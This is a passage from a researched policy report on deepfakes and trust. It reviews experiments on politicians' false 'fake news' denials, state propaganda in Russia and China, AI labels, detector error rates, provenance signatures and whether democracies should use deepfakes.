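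| The politician's response | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either false claim. The claims raised support among voters of all parties. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.28 standard deviations on the politician's own side and by 0.17 on the other side, even though the accusation might have been expected to annoy them.

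Schiff and colleagues think the claims mostly failed against video because people find it hard to believe that something they can see and hear is fake. The wording may also have mattered, because the politician only had to deny that a written report was true, but had to allege that a video was a deepfake. The one success against video came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in early 2021. The participants also came from a different survey panel, so the researchers could not tell which of these differences explained the success.

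Fakes have improved a lot since then. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the video results inconclusive and point out that the explanation assumes people still believe what they see. Many no longer do. Nearly half of Adena's readers thought a genuine press photograph came from AI. A politician who claims that a video is fake might be more successful today.

Someone who falsely dismisses a recording as AI-generated might still fail to convince people if it contains details they think AI couldn't produce. In Sudan, a public figure called Ardol said that a recording was made with AI, arguing that anyone could obtain samples of the speakers' voices. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* found that most of the commenters studied rejected this claim because they thought AI couldn't produce the recording's insider jokes and local jargon. They were judging the tools of the time, and this defence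 against false denials will weaken as people learn that AI can imitate jargon too.

### How much of the dividend comes from fakes

Politicians denied true stories long before AI. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim that nobody can know what is true with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also produced 0.06 more than the plain denial, but chance could explain that difference. The liar's dividend may therefore be mostly the ordinary benefit of denying a story, or plain denials may also work better now that people are suspicious. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because all its participants lived in the same suspicious country.

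The five experiments show that a politician gains by crying "fake news", but they can't show whether he would gain more if he or his allies first circulated more fakes, because none of them varied how common people thought fakes were. In Ternovski and colleagues' experiment, a warning about deepfakes made viewers more likely to take a genuine clip for a fake. Such a warning would presumably also make a false denial easier to believe, but nobody has yet tested a warning and a false denial together.

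It is unclear whether the claims work by making people doubt the story. Three of the experiments found no clear effect on belief in the scandal. The last experiment asked more precisely whether the politician had really said the offensive words. Of those who saw no response from him, 44% believed he had, compared with 36% of those who read that nobody can know what is true and 35% of those who read that his opponents were to blame. Some people may also have admired him for fighting back.

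A single false claim did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claim than after an apology, but probably because an apology confirms that the press got the story right. In a supplementary test in Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, some participants also read a correction saying that the politician's claim was false, and his gain from it effectively vanished. The gain thus depends on no credible source contradicting him, or on his supporters never hearing the contradiction.

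### Flooding people with contradictory stories

A government can go further and create the confusion it needs. Suppose its soldiers shell a hospital and a witness reports it. The government blames a rebel rocket, but only one citizen in twenty believes this. Its operators then use anonymous accounts to spread four more stories: a gas explosion, a staged film, an accident with stored weapons and an attack by a neighbouring state. A reader who finds all six stories equally plausible gives the witness's story and the rocket story the same one-in-six chance of being true. For the rocket story, that is more than three times what it had before.

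The same flood would be foolish for a government that 70% of its citizens had believed, because belief in its own version would drop to 17%. The tactic therefore suits rulers whom few people trusted to begin with. The stories don't need to persuade anyone or agree with each other. Generative AI helps by making it easy to write each version in many voices. Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, used similar reasoning when he responded to an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days". Schiff and colleagues drew on his remark when they wrote the politicians' claims for their study.

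Readers are seldom as helpless as the one in this example. They may know which of the six accounts comes from a named person with a track record, and subscribers to the Süddeutsche Zeitung visited the newspaper more often after learning how bad they were at recognising fakes. A ruler who wants to keep people confused may therefore have to silence the outlets they would turn to. If people suspect that he started the flood of stories, they will also doubt his own later messages, such as a warning to leave a valley before a dam breaks.

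There is little direct evidence, and none of the experiments in this section showed people several competing explanations of one event. In the closest one, by Altay and colleagues, people who saw more false headlines trusted the news less but judged each headline much as before. That resembles cynicism about the press more than an inability to decide what happened.

### Rulers who try it at home

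Autocrats might be expected to gain the most at home, because they control much of what their citizens read. Shortly before Russia's presidential election of March 2018, the television host Vladimir Solovyov posted a flattering documentary about Vladimir Putin on social media and passed it off as a leak, while state television advertised it. The fake leak was apparently meant to compete with the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's film about the wealth of the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev.

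*Can Authoritarian Propaganda Compete with the Opposition on Social Media?* reports on a telephone survey that Rochlitz, Schoors and Zakharov (2023) were already preparing in six medium-sized Russian cities. They told a third of their 1,533 respondents about the Putin film and a third about Navalny's, and sent each a link. They told the remaining third about neither. After the election they reached 862 respondents again and asked how they had voted.

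News of the Putin film made no difference to his vote overall. Among people who got their news only from traditional media such as television and newspapers, it raised his vote by 12% or about 15% (the paper gives both figures). It had no reliable effect on people who also read news online, the film's intended audience, and it cut his vote by 16% among those of them who were dissatisfied with the government. Navalny's film reduced Putin's vote by 9 percentage points overall. Neither film had a significant effect on turnout in the whole sample, so there is little sign that the regime's film persuaded the regime's critics to stay at home.

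Only 212 of the people reached twice relied on traditional media alone, and results for the smaller subgroups are even less reliable. The experiment also measures the effect of an advertisement and a link, whether or not people watched the film. Some respondents may have hesitated to tell a stranger on the telephone that they had voted against Putin. It is still plausible that propaganda helped the regime among people who relied on traditional media, while the regime looked worse to people who used other sources. This pattern agrees with Shirikov's finding that Russian state media owe their influence to people already inclined to believe them.

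### Gains that do not require trust

Autocrats may also gain from publicizing the failings of other countries, as China's state media often do. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* examined more than 800,000 posts from five state-affiliated accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. In most months before 2020, between a quarter and a half of the state-owned outlets' posts about Western democracies were negative, and the share rose sharply during the pandemic. Most of the negative posts described chaos or suffering.

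The researcher then showed a randomly chosen group of people in China a post about social and political disorder in the United States. They thought worse of Western democracy and were less keen on democratic reform in China than people who had not seen the post. They also reported more fear, which statistically accounted for a substantial part of these differences, but the researcher could not assign fear at random, so it may not have caused them. Support for the Chinese government rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

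*How Soft Propaganda Persuades* describes a similar gap among more than 6,800 people in China who watched nationalist clips from television dramas, social media and newscasts. The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility lasted for up to a week. The clips did not change viewers' opinions of the government's performance or how willing they said they were to protest.

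Cruder propaganda can lower opinions of the government outright. Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* reports an experiment with 598 Chinese internet users in April 2016. Some read a poem idolising Xi Jinping by an editor at the Xinhua news agency. Others read either a state media attack on Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party, or a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with the state's New Year television gala.

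Taken together, the three messages lowered people's opinion of the country and the regime by 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and the poem had the largest effect. Readers also became more interested in moving abroad, but their willingness to join a protest fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang argues that a government able to impose such absurd messages on everybody must be powerful, so protest looks hopeless even to people who now like the government less. Alternatively, the messages may have reminded participants to be careful about what they wrote in a survey, even an anonymous one.

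A ruler who measures success by the absence of protest can benefit even as trust in him falls. Huang warns that this trade-off becomes dangerous if the state's power later weakens, because people who obeyed out of fear would have less reason to support it.

Small effects in these experiments are hard to interpret because the participants had already been exposed to propaganda all their lives. *Framing Foreign Aid* found that state media's arguments for aid had no average effect on Chinese respondents, who mostly supported it already, probably because they had heard the arguments for years. Earlier exposure could also explain the weak effects on support for the government. Another post adds little, but without the propaganda the public might think quite differently of its rulers.

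All these messages were openly pro-government or came from outlets that Chinese and Russian audiences know to be close to the state. They are evidence of how home audiences respond to propaganda in general, but they don't show how citizens would respond if they caught their government secretly using AI to fake a rival's confession.

### Which sponsors can afford it

Discovery of an influence operation does little further damage to a sponsor that already has little credibility. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that her government would make a particular announcement if it were false, and the discovery raises this to 50%. Before hearing the announcement, she considered it 10% likely to be true, and she is sure the government would make it if it were. Her belief after hearing it is then 18%, down from 22% without the discovery. If the discovery instead raised the chance of a false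 announcement from 2% to 12%, her belief would fall from 85% to 48%. The same ten-point rise lowers belief in the more trusted government's announcement by 37 points, compared with 4 for the less trusted one.

A sponsor with a reputation to lose can protect it by using separate channels, but only while people see those channels as unconnected. The TikTok influencers helped China in part because viewers did not hold them responsible for what the foreign ministry said. If a state secretly pays such influencers and investigators reveal the payments, viewers may connect every cheerful video to the ministry. That risk is smaller for a government whose supporters control most of what its citizens hear.

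Loyal supporters also protect a sponsor from losing trust. Kao found that China-friendly readers accepted news that sceptics recognised as Beijing's, and Ognyanova and colleagues found that visiting fake news sites was associated with more trust in Congress among people whose own side controlled it. A party can rely on such supporters if there are enough of them, but a health service needs wider trust, because a vaccination campaign that reaches only the government's voters leaves many other people open to infection.

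Democratic agencies therefore have the most to lose. A health service, an election office or a flood warning centre has to persuade people who dislike the government, often of things they find unlikely. If such an agency is caught running a covert influence operation in a country with a free press, journalists will keep reporting on it. Nor does general distrust give these agencies a liar's dividend in their main work, since people who doubt a flood warning are less likely to act on it.

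A politician who dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake may keep his job, while the agencies under him have to deal with a public that has learned to dismiss recordings. Schiff and colleagues did not ask about trust in agencies, so the size of that harm is unknown. They do point out that if people rarely believe a politician who calls a real video fake, they may not believe one who truthfully calls a video fake either. An election office that has to disown a deepfake of its own director would face the same disbelief.

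## What labels, detectors and proof of origin do to trust

An election office that has to disown a fake or vouch for a genuine recording needs evidence that people will accept. It could point to a label on the item, a detector's result, or a record attached to the file at creation. These can help establish where an item came from, but not whether it is true.

### How the tools work

Platforms and publishers may show readers a process label, which describes how an item was made ("AI-generated"), or a harm label, which warns that it may mislead. Most large platforms ask people to declare realistic AI material when they upload it, and their software also adds labels when it finds certain marks in a file. Neither an AI label nor its absence shows whether an item is true. A charity may illustrate a true report of a famine with an AI picture, and a genuine photograph of an old flood needs no AI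 label even if someone posts it as a picture of today's.

A detector is software trained on real and synthetic examples to find traces of AI generation that people cannot see. It scores each item, and someone has to choose the score above which an item counts as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items, much as a general sceptic rejects more lies and more truths. The verdict is an estimate, and it can be badly wrong for items from a generator missing from the training examples.

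Under C2PA, an industry standard, the program that makes or edits a picture can attach a provenance record that lists the tool, the author and the edits, and sign it cryptographically. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed data. The whole record is easy to remove, though, because a screenshot copies the picture without it.

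AI companies also use watermarks, patterns hidden in the picture itself, which can survive after a platform has stripped the attached data. They are not always easy to read, and The Intercept got conflicting results when it looked for Google's watermark in the White House photograph. A picture without a watermark may be real, or it may have been made with a tool that doesn't add one.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how well machine-readable marks survive on social media. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. Fifteen of the files carried the marks, which European law now requires many AI tools to add. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, ranging from 14 of 17 on Instagram to 7 of 17 on X. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of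 the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still find.

### What labels do to belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared label wordings. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. Some posts had no label, and the others had a process label, a harm label or a combination.

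Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that called the image both AI-generated and misleading lowered it by 0.34. "Manipulated" and "False" also made people less willing to share the post, but people who saw only "AI-generated" were about as willing to share it as people who saw no label. A plain AI label would therefore do little to limit how widely an operator's story is shared.

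Every post in these experiments was misleading, so they cannot show what labels do to true ones. The earlier *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels on both true and false headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate and people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false. The reader of The Conversation who saw a label on a picture made a similar assumption, concluding that AI had written the article too.

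That doubt does not seem to spread far. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). About half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. They rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did and were slightly less interested in the policy, but they were no more worried about online misinformation in general. In van der Meer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, general warnings made people doubt unrelated true headlines.

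Half of the British participants had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. Going by the published estimates, the label lowered the article's rating by about 0.08 points in that group and about 0.24 points among the rest. Wang and colleagues think the explanation made AI seem more normal. If so, the effect of a label may have shrunk since 2024, when about half of their participants had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Nobody knows whether the public has since become more relaxed about AI or more suspicious of it.

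The label did not reduce support for basic income either, but all the participants had read the article and nobody had measured their views beforehand, so the study could not show whether the article had persuaded anyone. If it hadn't, there was no effect for the label to reduce. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* by asking 1,601 Americans for their opinions before and after they read a GPT-4o message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

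The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that gain by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the margin of error ruled out a loss of more than about two points. Inattention does not explain this, since 95% of people told that AI had written the message believed it. Their ratings of the message's accuracy did not fall either, whereas the British readers' ratings did. Gallegos and colleagues called the AI an "expert", which may have reassured people, and they chose topics on which few Americans held firm views.

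A covert operator depends on readers not knowing who is behind a message, and these labels disclosed the use of AI but not the sponsor. An American who learns that a machine wrote an argument about drug imports can still judge it on its merits, but she might react differently if she learned that a foreign ministry had ordered it. Wittenberg and colleagues did not ask what participants thought of the person who had posted the image, so the label experiments do not directly measure the reputational cost to a sponsor.

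### Fakes that escape the label

Readers who get used to labels may conclude that anything without one is genuine. Psychologists similarly found that fact-check warnings on some false stories made people trust the unmarked ones more. Wittenberg and colleagues raise the same worry about AI labels, but cite as a reason for doubt a study by Altay and Gilardi that left half of the AI-generated headlines unlabelled in one condition.

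A later experiment, reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), found the effect in an unexpected place. Its 1,354 participants in the United States and the European Union saw 24 posts and said whether they believed each claim. Half the claims were true and half were false, and within each group half had an AI-generated picture. For example, a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series had an AI-generated picture, and a false claim about a new species in Chernobyl had a real photograph.

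| Post | Effect of a platform that labels AI pictures |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | People rejected it more often |
| True claim, AI picture | People believed it less often |
| False claim, real photograph | People believed it more often |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear effect |

People treated the label as a rough sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a rough sign that it was true. They correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI picture was labelled and 82.1% when it was not, a small benefit. Overall, the labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their d′ fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a barely statistically significant difference. Their general readiness to believe did not change, but the labels shifted some of their doubt from miscaptioned photographs to true posts with AI illustrations.

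The researchers mislabelled two in every six posts they showed to a third of the participants, who still relied on the labels.

In their audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They judged 43 of them, or 11%, to be deepfakes, and only 14 of the 43 had a platform's AI label. They may have missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted only posts with clear signs of AI or other manipulation.

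Suppose a reader knows that 11% of the pictures she sees are deepfakes, and that platforms label a third of them and never label a genuine picture by mistake. The chance that an unlabelled picture is a deepfake is then just under 8%, so she should be only a little more confident in it than before. If platforms labelled 95% of deepfakes, the chance would fall to 0.6%, and she could reasonably be much more confident. But the few unlabelled fakes would mostly come from people who had deliberately removed the identifying marks, as a competent influence operation would. Labelling other people's fakes better could therefore make that operation's fakes more convincing.

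### The detector's arithmetic

Because labels depend on marks that an operator can remove, governments and newspapers may turn to detectors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If it checks 1,000 official images, 10 of which are synthetic, it will flag 9 of the synthetic images and about 50 of the genuine ones. Only about 15% of the flagged images would be synthetic.

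The detector in this example is good, but most of its flags are wrong because so few of the images are fake. If r is the share of images that are synthetic, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine images that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is rt/(rt + (1 − r)f). A flag from the same software is therefore more likely to be right on a social media feed full of fakes than on a ministry's press photographs.

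Detectors in 2026 do much worse than the invented one on the kinds of images that circulate online. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems, including specialised detectors and general-purpose AI models, on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The table uses these systems' error rates to calculate how many flags would be correct among official images, if 1% were synthetic, and among posts like those in the audit, where 11% were deepfakes.

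| System | Synthetic images caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 1% are synthetic | Flags that are right if 11% are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 15% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general-purpose) | 60% | 1.6% | 28% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (general-purpose) | 57% | 3.1% | 16% | 69% |
| UniGenDet (specialised) | 45% | 9.6% | 5% | 37% |
| Average of ten image-only detectors | 28% | 11.6% | 2% | 23% |

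Gemini had the best overall score but missed 4 of every 10 fakes. All ten image-only detectors scored below their own averages across eight earlier benchmarks. One that the researchers trained scored 95% on the earlier tests and 61% on this one, where guessing would give 50%. Yu and colleagues left out obviously stylised artwork, so the detectors might do better on the cruder AI pictures common on social media.

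Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one Chinese case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. Most detectors miss such edits because nearly all of the picture is genuine.

The general-purpose models lead partly because they can draw on information about the news. Kimi rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such information would not help with a picture of something that happened an hour ago, when an official denial or warning matters most. Surrounding text also helped. Among images that came inside a post or collage, Gemini caught 78% when given the whole post or collage and 60% when the researchers cropped it to the picture.

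Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) found in *The Synthetic Media Shift* that detectors caught a smaller share of AI images posted on X in each successive year from 2023 to 2025, while false alarms stayed fairly stable. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated what happens to videos when people share them by shrinking them, cutting the frame rate and adding a news-style badge. AI models specially trained to spot synthetic video caught 46% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% after. Human reviewers were not a safe alternative, since they judged real videos to be AI-made 22.8% of the time.

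### Genuine images called fake

Wrongly flagging a genuine government image can do more harm than missing a fake. If a newspaper publishes all 59 flags from the example, a reader who takes each one for a forgery will think that the ministry fabricates about 6% of its images, when only 1% are synthetic. Suppose the ministry then shows her a picture of an event she had thought 1% likely, such as a dam about to burst. The formula for the sponsor's own channel puts her belief at 15%, but with the correct figure of 1% for synthetic images it would have been 50%. Even the nine correct flags do not prove that the ministry lied, because a ministry may use an AI picture to illustrate an honest leaflet.

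*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that in 2026 the commercial detector Hive gave a 96.9% probability that a genuine video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu was AI-generated. Netanyahu had posted the video, which showed him in a café, to counter false claims that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Opponents of Israel cited Hive's result as proof that he was dead. A filter or light edit seems to have blurred the video's background and caused the error.

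Blachez and colleagues, who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also tested five commercial detectors on 15 genuine photographs connected with the war. Ten of the 75 verdicts were wrong, and six of those came from one tool. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes on the genuine photographs, but Sightengine detected only 5 of 15 versions altered with AI to change their meaning. Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the tools, but the results show that any detection threshold involves a trade-off between wrongly flagging genuine photographs and missing altered ones.

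The researchers also used AI to improve the lighting and blur the backgrounds of the same photographs, as a press officer might. Detectors flagged between 27% and 93% of the edited versions, depending on the tool. An official photographer who uses AI to touch up a real photograph therefore risks having it called a fake.

Someone who wants to dismiss genuine evidence can run it through several detectors and publish only the result that supports their claim. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of genuine pictures and their errors were unrelated, about 23% of genuine pictures would be flagged by at least one. A politician caught on a real recording could then cite a detector as well as deny the recording, which should increase the liar's dividend, although no experiment has tested this.

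People sometimes change their minds about whether an image is AI-generated after seeing a detector's verdict. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed 292 people in Britain images for ten seconds each. Participants judged whether AI had made each image, then saw a detector's verdict and could change their answer. They changed it in 41% of cases when the images looked realistic and in 34% when they did not. Participants were more likely to change their answer if they had been unsure of it, were younger or had a positive view of AI.

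Participants knew that such tools make mistakes, but the researchers had chosen a detector that was right about all their images, so the study did not test whether people would have followed a wrong verdict as readily. Participants relied on the detector most for realistic images, but detectors often failed on Yu and colleagues' collection of images that had passed for photographs.

A wrong label might also damage trust in whoever published the image. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups with a total of 18 people, and a few said that mislabelled images would make them doubt the source of a post, such as a newspaper. One participant would forgive an occasional error but would start to question a source that kept making them. The sample is too small to show how common this reaction is.

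Detectors can still be useful if people check their results before publishing them. In the example, a newsroom that used the detector to decide which images to investigate would check 59 instead of 1,000 and find nine of the ten synthetic ones. The detector would be wrong just as often, but a wrong flag would take up an hour of a journalist's time instead of damaging the ministry's credibility.

### Confirming what is true

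A provenance record can do the opposite by letting a reader confirm that an item is genuine. The Peruvian head teacher, for example, might get an unexpected order by email in the education authority's name. If forgers write 5% of such emails, and she had thought the order only 1% likely, she should give it a 17% chance of being real. If the authority signs its emails with a key that forgers do not have, she need only allow for the authority's own fabrications. If she thinks it fabricates one message in a thousand, she should be 91% sure that a signed order is real, however many forgeries are in circulation.

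A signature sets genuine messages apart from the start in a way forgers cannot copy, whereas a detector has to sort genuine messages from forged ones after they have mixed. A detector that wrongly flags a true message makes people believe it less than if nobody had checked. If a true message loses its signature on the way, readers judge it as they did before signatures existed.

That holds only as long as people do not treat a missing signature as a sign of forgery. If they did, a genuine flood warning shared as a screenshot would look suspicious, and platforms strip most of the records that would show where it came from. An authority could reduce the problem by keeping an official page where anyone can check its messages, whatever has happened to the copy they received.

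A signature proves where an image came from, but not that it is accurate. The White House could have signed its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, and the signature would have been valid. An edit history might have revealed the change, but only if the software had recorded it and nobody had removed the record before signing. Covert operators would not sign their material, so provenance records are of little use for tracing a hidden sponsor.

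Proof of origin would mainly benefit the institutions that operators impersonate. A Bolivian who doubted the clip about La Paz's water could have checked whether the water company had signed such an announcement. But the operators presented the clip as a leak, and people don't expect leaks to carry an official signature.

Signatures could also benefit a dishonest sponsor. They would protect a lying ministry's credibility from forgers as well as they would an honest health service's, until somebody traced fakes posted from hidden accounts back to the ministry.

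All this assumes that people check, and there is very little evidence that they do. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked focus groups how platforms might identify AI pictures, many participants thought of detectors, but only a few mentioned data embedded in the file, which several platforms already used. After the researchers explained the options, many preferred embedded data because it doesn't depend on users being honest or a detector being right. Some were surprised at how easily anyone can remove it.

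Platforms also make the information hard to find. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away, so that 40% of Instagram's labels were not directly visible. The researchers needed four tools to inspect the marks in their own files, and few readers will do that for a picture on their phone.

None of these studies measured whether readers open provenance records, or whether doing so makes them trust an institution more. The closest evidence is Adena and colleagues' experiment, in which naming the press agency under a real photograph did little to convince readers that it was real. A forger can type a credit too, so a signature that readers could check might reassure them more, if they knew what it was.

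## Rules for governments' own use of synthetic media and for public warnings

Digital signatures cannot stop a ministry from signing a picture it has altered, or from posting fakes through accounts that nobody connects with it. Only rules about what officials may fabricate could do that. Governments also have to decide how to publicise influence operations run by others without making people doubt true messages, and whether to fund the detection of fakes or the confirmation of genuine announcements first.

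### Whether a democracy should fabricate

In March 2023 The Intercept reported that US Special Operations Command was seeking deepfake technology. A year later, in the CSIS paper *Government Use of Deepfakes*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian examined when a democracy might be justified in using deepfakes. They put five invented scenarios to six experts, including two retired generals, a former intelligence chief and a former White House lawyer. In one scenario, intelligence agencies hope to bring down a dictator with fake videos, including one of him laughing at the deaths of protesters. In another, a government tries to calm a falling stock market with a fake video of a company's critic vouching for the company's technology.

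All six experts opposed governments deceiving their own populations, and none thought a government should help a company do so. Five liked the idea of a drug company planting flawed designs for thieves to steal, since hardly anyone but a thief would see them.

Byman and his co-authors concluded that a government should weigh seven factors before using a deepfake and, with rare exceptions, decide against it because discovery would damage its credibility. The factors lead to very different conclusions about two operations a country might consider. In the first, its army is at war and broadcasts an AI imitation of an enemy commander ordering his unit to withdraw. In the second, the country uses AI-made "citizens" on social media to turn a foreign public against a rival.

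| Factor | Faked order to an enemy unit | Fake citizens addressing a foreign public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely effect | Hours of confusion, unless the unit checks its orders | Uncertain, since real users ignore many such accounts |
| Audience | One unit, if the recording does not spread | Anyone online, including voters at home |
| Harm to civilians | Depends on where the unit goes | Could be serious if the posts concern health or safety |
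| Law | Usually a lawful trick of war | Usually lawful unless it amounts to coercion |
| Person shown | A real officer | Nobody real, but the accounts pose as local opinion |
| Goal | Protecting soldiers from immediate danger | Usually a political advantage |
| Traceability | The enemy soon guesses, and expects deception anyway | The risk grows with every month and every account |

The law of war lets armies trick each other. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations, lists fake orders that appear to come from the enemy's own side among the permitted ruses. An army may not abuse legal protections, for example by luring officers into an ambush with a false invitation to meet the Red Cross. In peacetime, a state may not coerce another over matters such as its choice of government. Propaganda usually does not count as coercion, though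 lawyers disagree about what does.

Traceability makes the biggest difference, because fake citizens have to stay hidden for as long as a campaign runs, while a faked order only has to fool one unit for an afternoon. As a hypothetical example, if investigators had a 3% chance of exposing a campaign each month, they would have a 52% chance of exposing it within two years.

The faked order still carries risks. A retired American officer told Byman and colleagues that nobody can confine such material to its intended audience, and civilians who heard the recording might take a road the enemy still held. Soldiers who have learned to distrust their commander's voice may also ignore a real order to cease fire.

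Major John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants the United States to develop deepfakes for deceiving enemies in armed conflict, for instance by making a commander appear to be in several places at once. He opposes using them short of war because he thinks the damage to American credibility would outweigh any benefit.

Tramazzo distinguishes war from peace more clearly than he distinguishes an enemy audience from a home audience. He imagines Volodymyr Zelenskyy agreeing to a deepfake that would keep him on the news if he were killed, to hide his death from Russia. Ukrainians would be watching the same news, and all six CSIS experts opposed deceiving a government's own people.

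One of those experts, a technology executive, would never use deepfakes first but would answer an adversary's with a flood of them. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a separate Brookings Institution paper, rejects this kind of retaliation because democracies depend more on an informed public than their adversaries do. A flood of competing stories also reduces belief in any account that most people had accepted, which supports the paper's position.

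### How much of the credibility argument is evidence

The CSIS report warns that a government's word could lose value "for years, if not decades" once people can credibly accuse it of lying as a matter of policy. The report does not measure this loss, and its six interviews could not have done so. The available measurements suggest smaller losses for the sponsor. Filipinos' trust in the United States showed no visible fall in the year after Reuters exposed the Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines, and American voters did not rate parties lower for using AI deceptively.

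The evidence of harm is stronger for institutions that had no part in the deception than for the sponsor. After the CIA's vaccination ruse, vaccination fell in the Pakistani districts most receptive to the Taliban's message, although health services had not planned the ruse. Harm to others is therefore a better-supported reason for a presumption against covert fakes than damage to the sponsor's reputation. Polling that shows the last scandal did not damage that reputation would not address the harm to others.

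The claim that discovery is likely also rests on judgement. *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, 2024) says that the public usually finds out, through fact-checkers, officials who leak a clever success or, in future, better detectors. But nobody can count the operations that stayed secret, so the known cases cannot show what share came to light. The expectation of better detectors is also hard to reconcile with the Brookings paper, which shares two of the same authors and predicted that detection would fail in the long run. Recent tests support the Brookings view. Leaks and careless operators look like a greater danger to a sponsor than detectors do.

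Some of the six experts made an exception for fakes that depict something true. They thought a government could publish a synthetic picture of soldiers filling burial pits where no journalist can go. Byman and colleagues reply that the government may get the details wrong, and that people who discover the errors may conclude there were no pits. The killers would then benefit from the "liar's dividend", because they could more easily dismiss the truth as fake.

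They suggest releasing such a picture openly and labelling it a dramatisation. In Li and Lu's experiment, readers accepted AI images more readily when a news organisation said it had used them to protect victims. The same explanation might work for a government.

### Who should decide

The Brookings paper predicted that democracies would use deepfakes whatever scholars advised, and cited the vaccination ruse as an example of the risks a government will take for a valuable target. It therefore proposed a Deepfakes Equities Process, in which agencies with different interests, or "equities", would review each proposed use of a deepfake.

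A deepfake equities process would borrow from the procedure that American agencies follow when they find a previously unknown flaw in software. They can exploit the flaw against an enemy or tell the manufacturer, who can then protect everybody. As Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, the agency that finds the flaw reports it to a secretariat, which has one business day to notify the ten agencies involved. The agencies try to agree and vote if they cannot, and any agency in the minority can appeal to the National Security Council.

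Suppose the military wants to release a deepfake just before an invasion, showing Vladimir Putin bragging that he can fool his own people. Other agencies might object that it would be more effective after the war began, that it would deceive Americans too, or that viewers would later doubt genuine footage of Russian atrocities. The Commerce Department might worry that social media companies would stop cooperating with a government that had used their platforms to manipulate users.

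In the sponsor's inequality, an agency acting alone counts only its own share (s) of the general loss of credibility (L). A review committee that included the other agencies that bear the loss would count more of it. In the invented example, a benefit of 10 justified the operation to a sponsor that expected to lose 9, but would not justify it to a committee that counted the whole expected loss of 54.

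The review body proposed by CSIS would include officials from the State, Defense, Justice and Treasury departments and one from the national intelligence director's staff. At least at first, it would send every recommendation to use a deepfake to the president. It would probably also include someone from outside government, with a security clearance, to speak for the public. In CSIS's example, a health expert in that role warns that a leaked deepfake could weaken calls for vaccination. After what happened in Pakistan, health and emergency agencies should have permanent seats.

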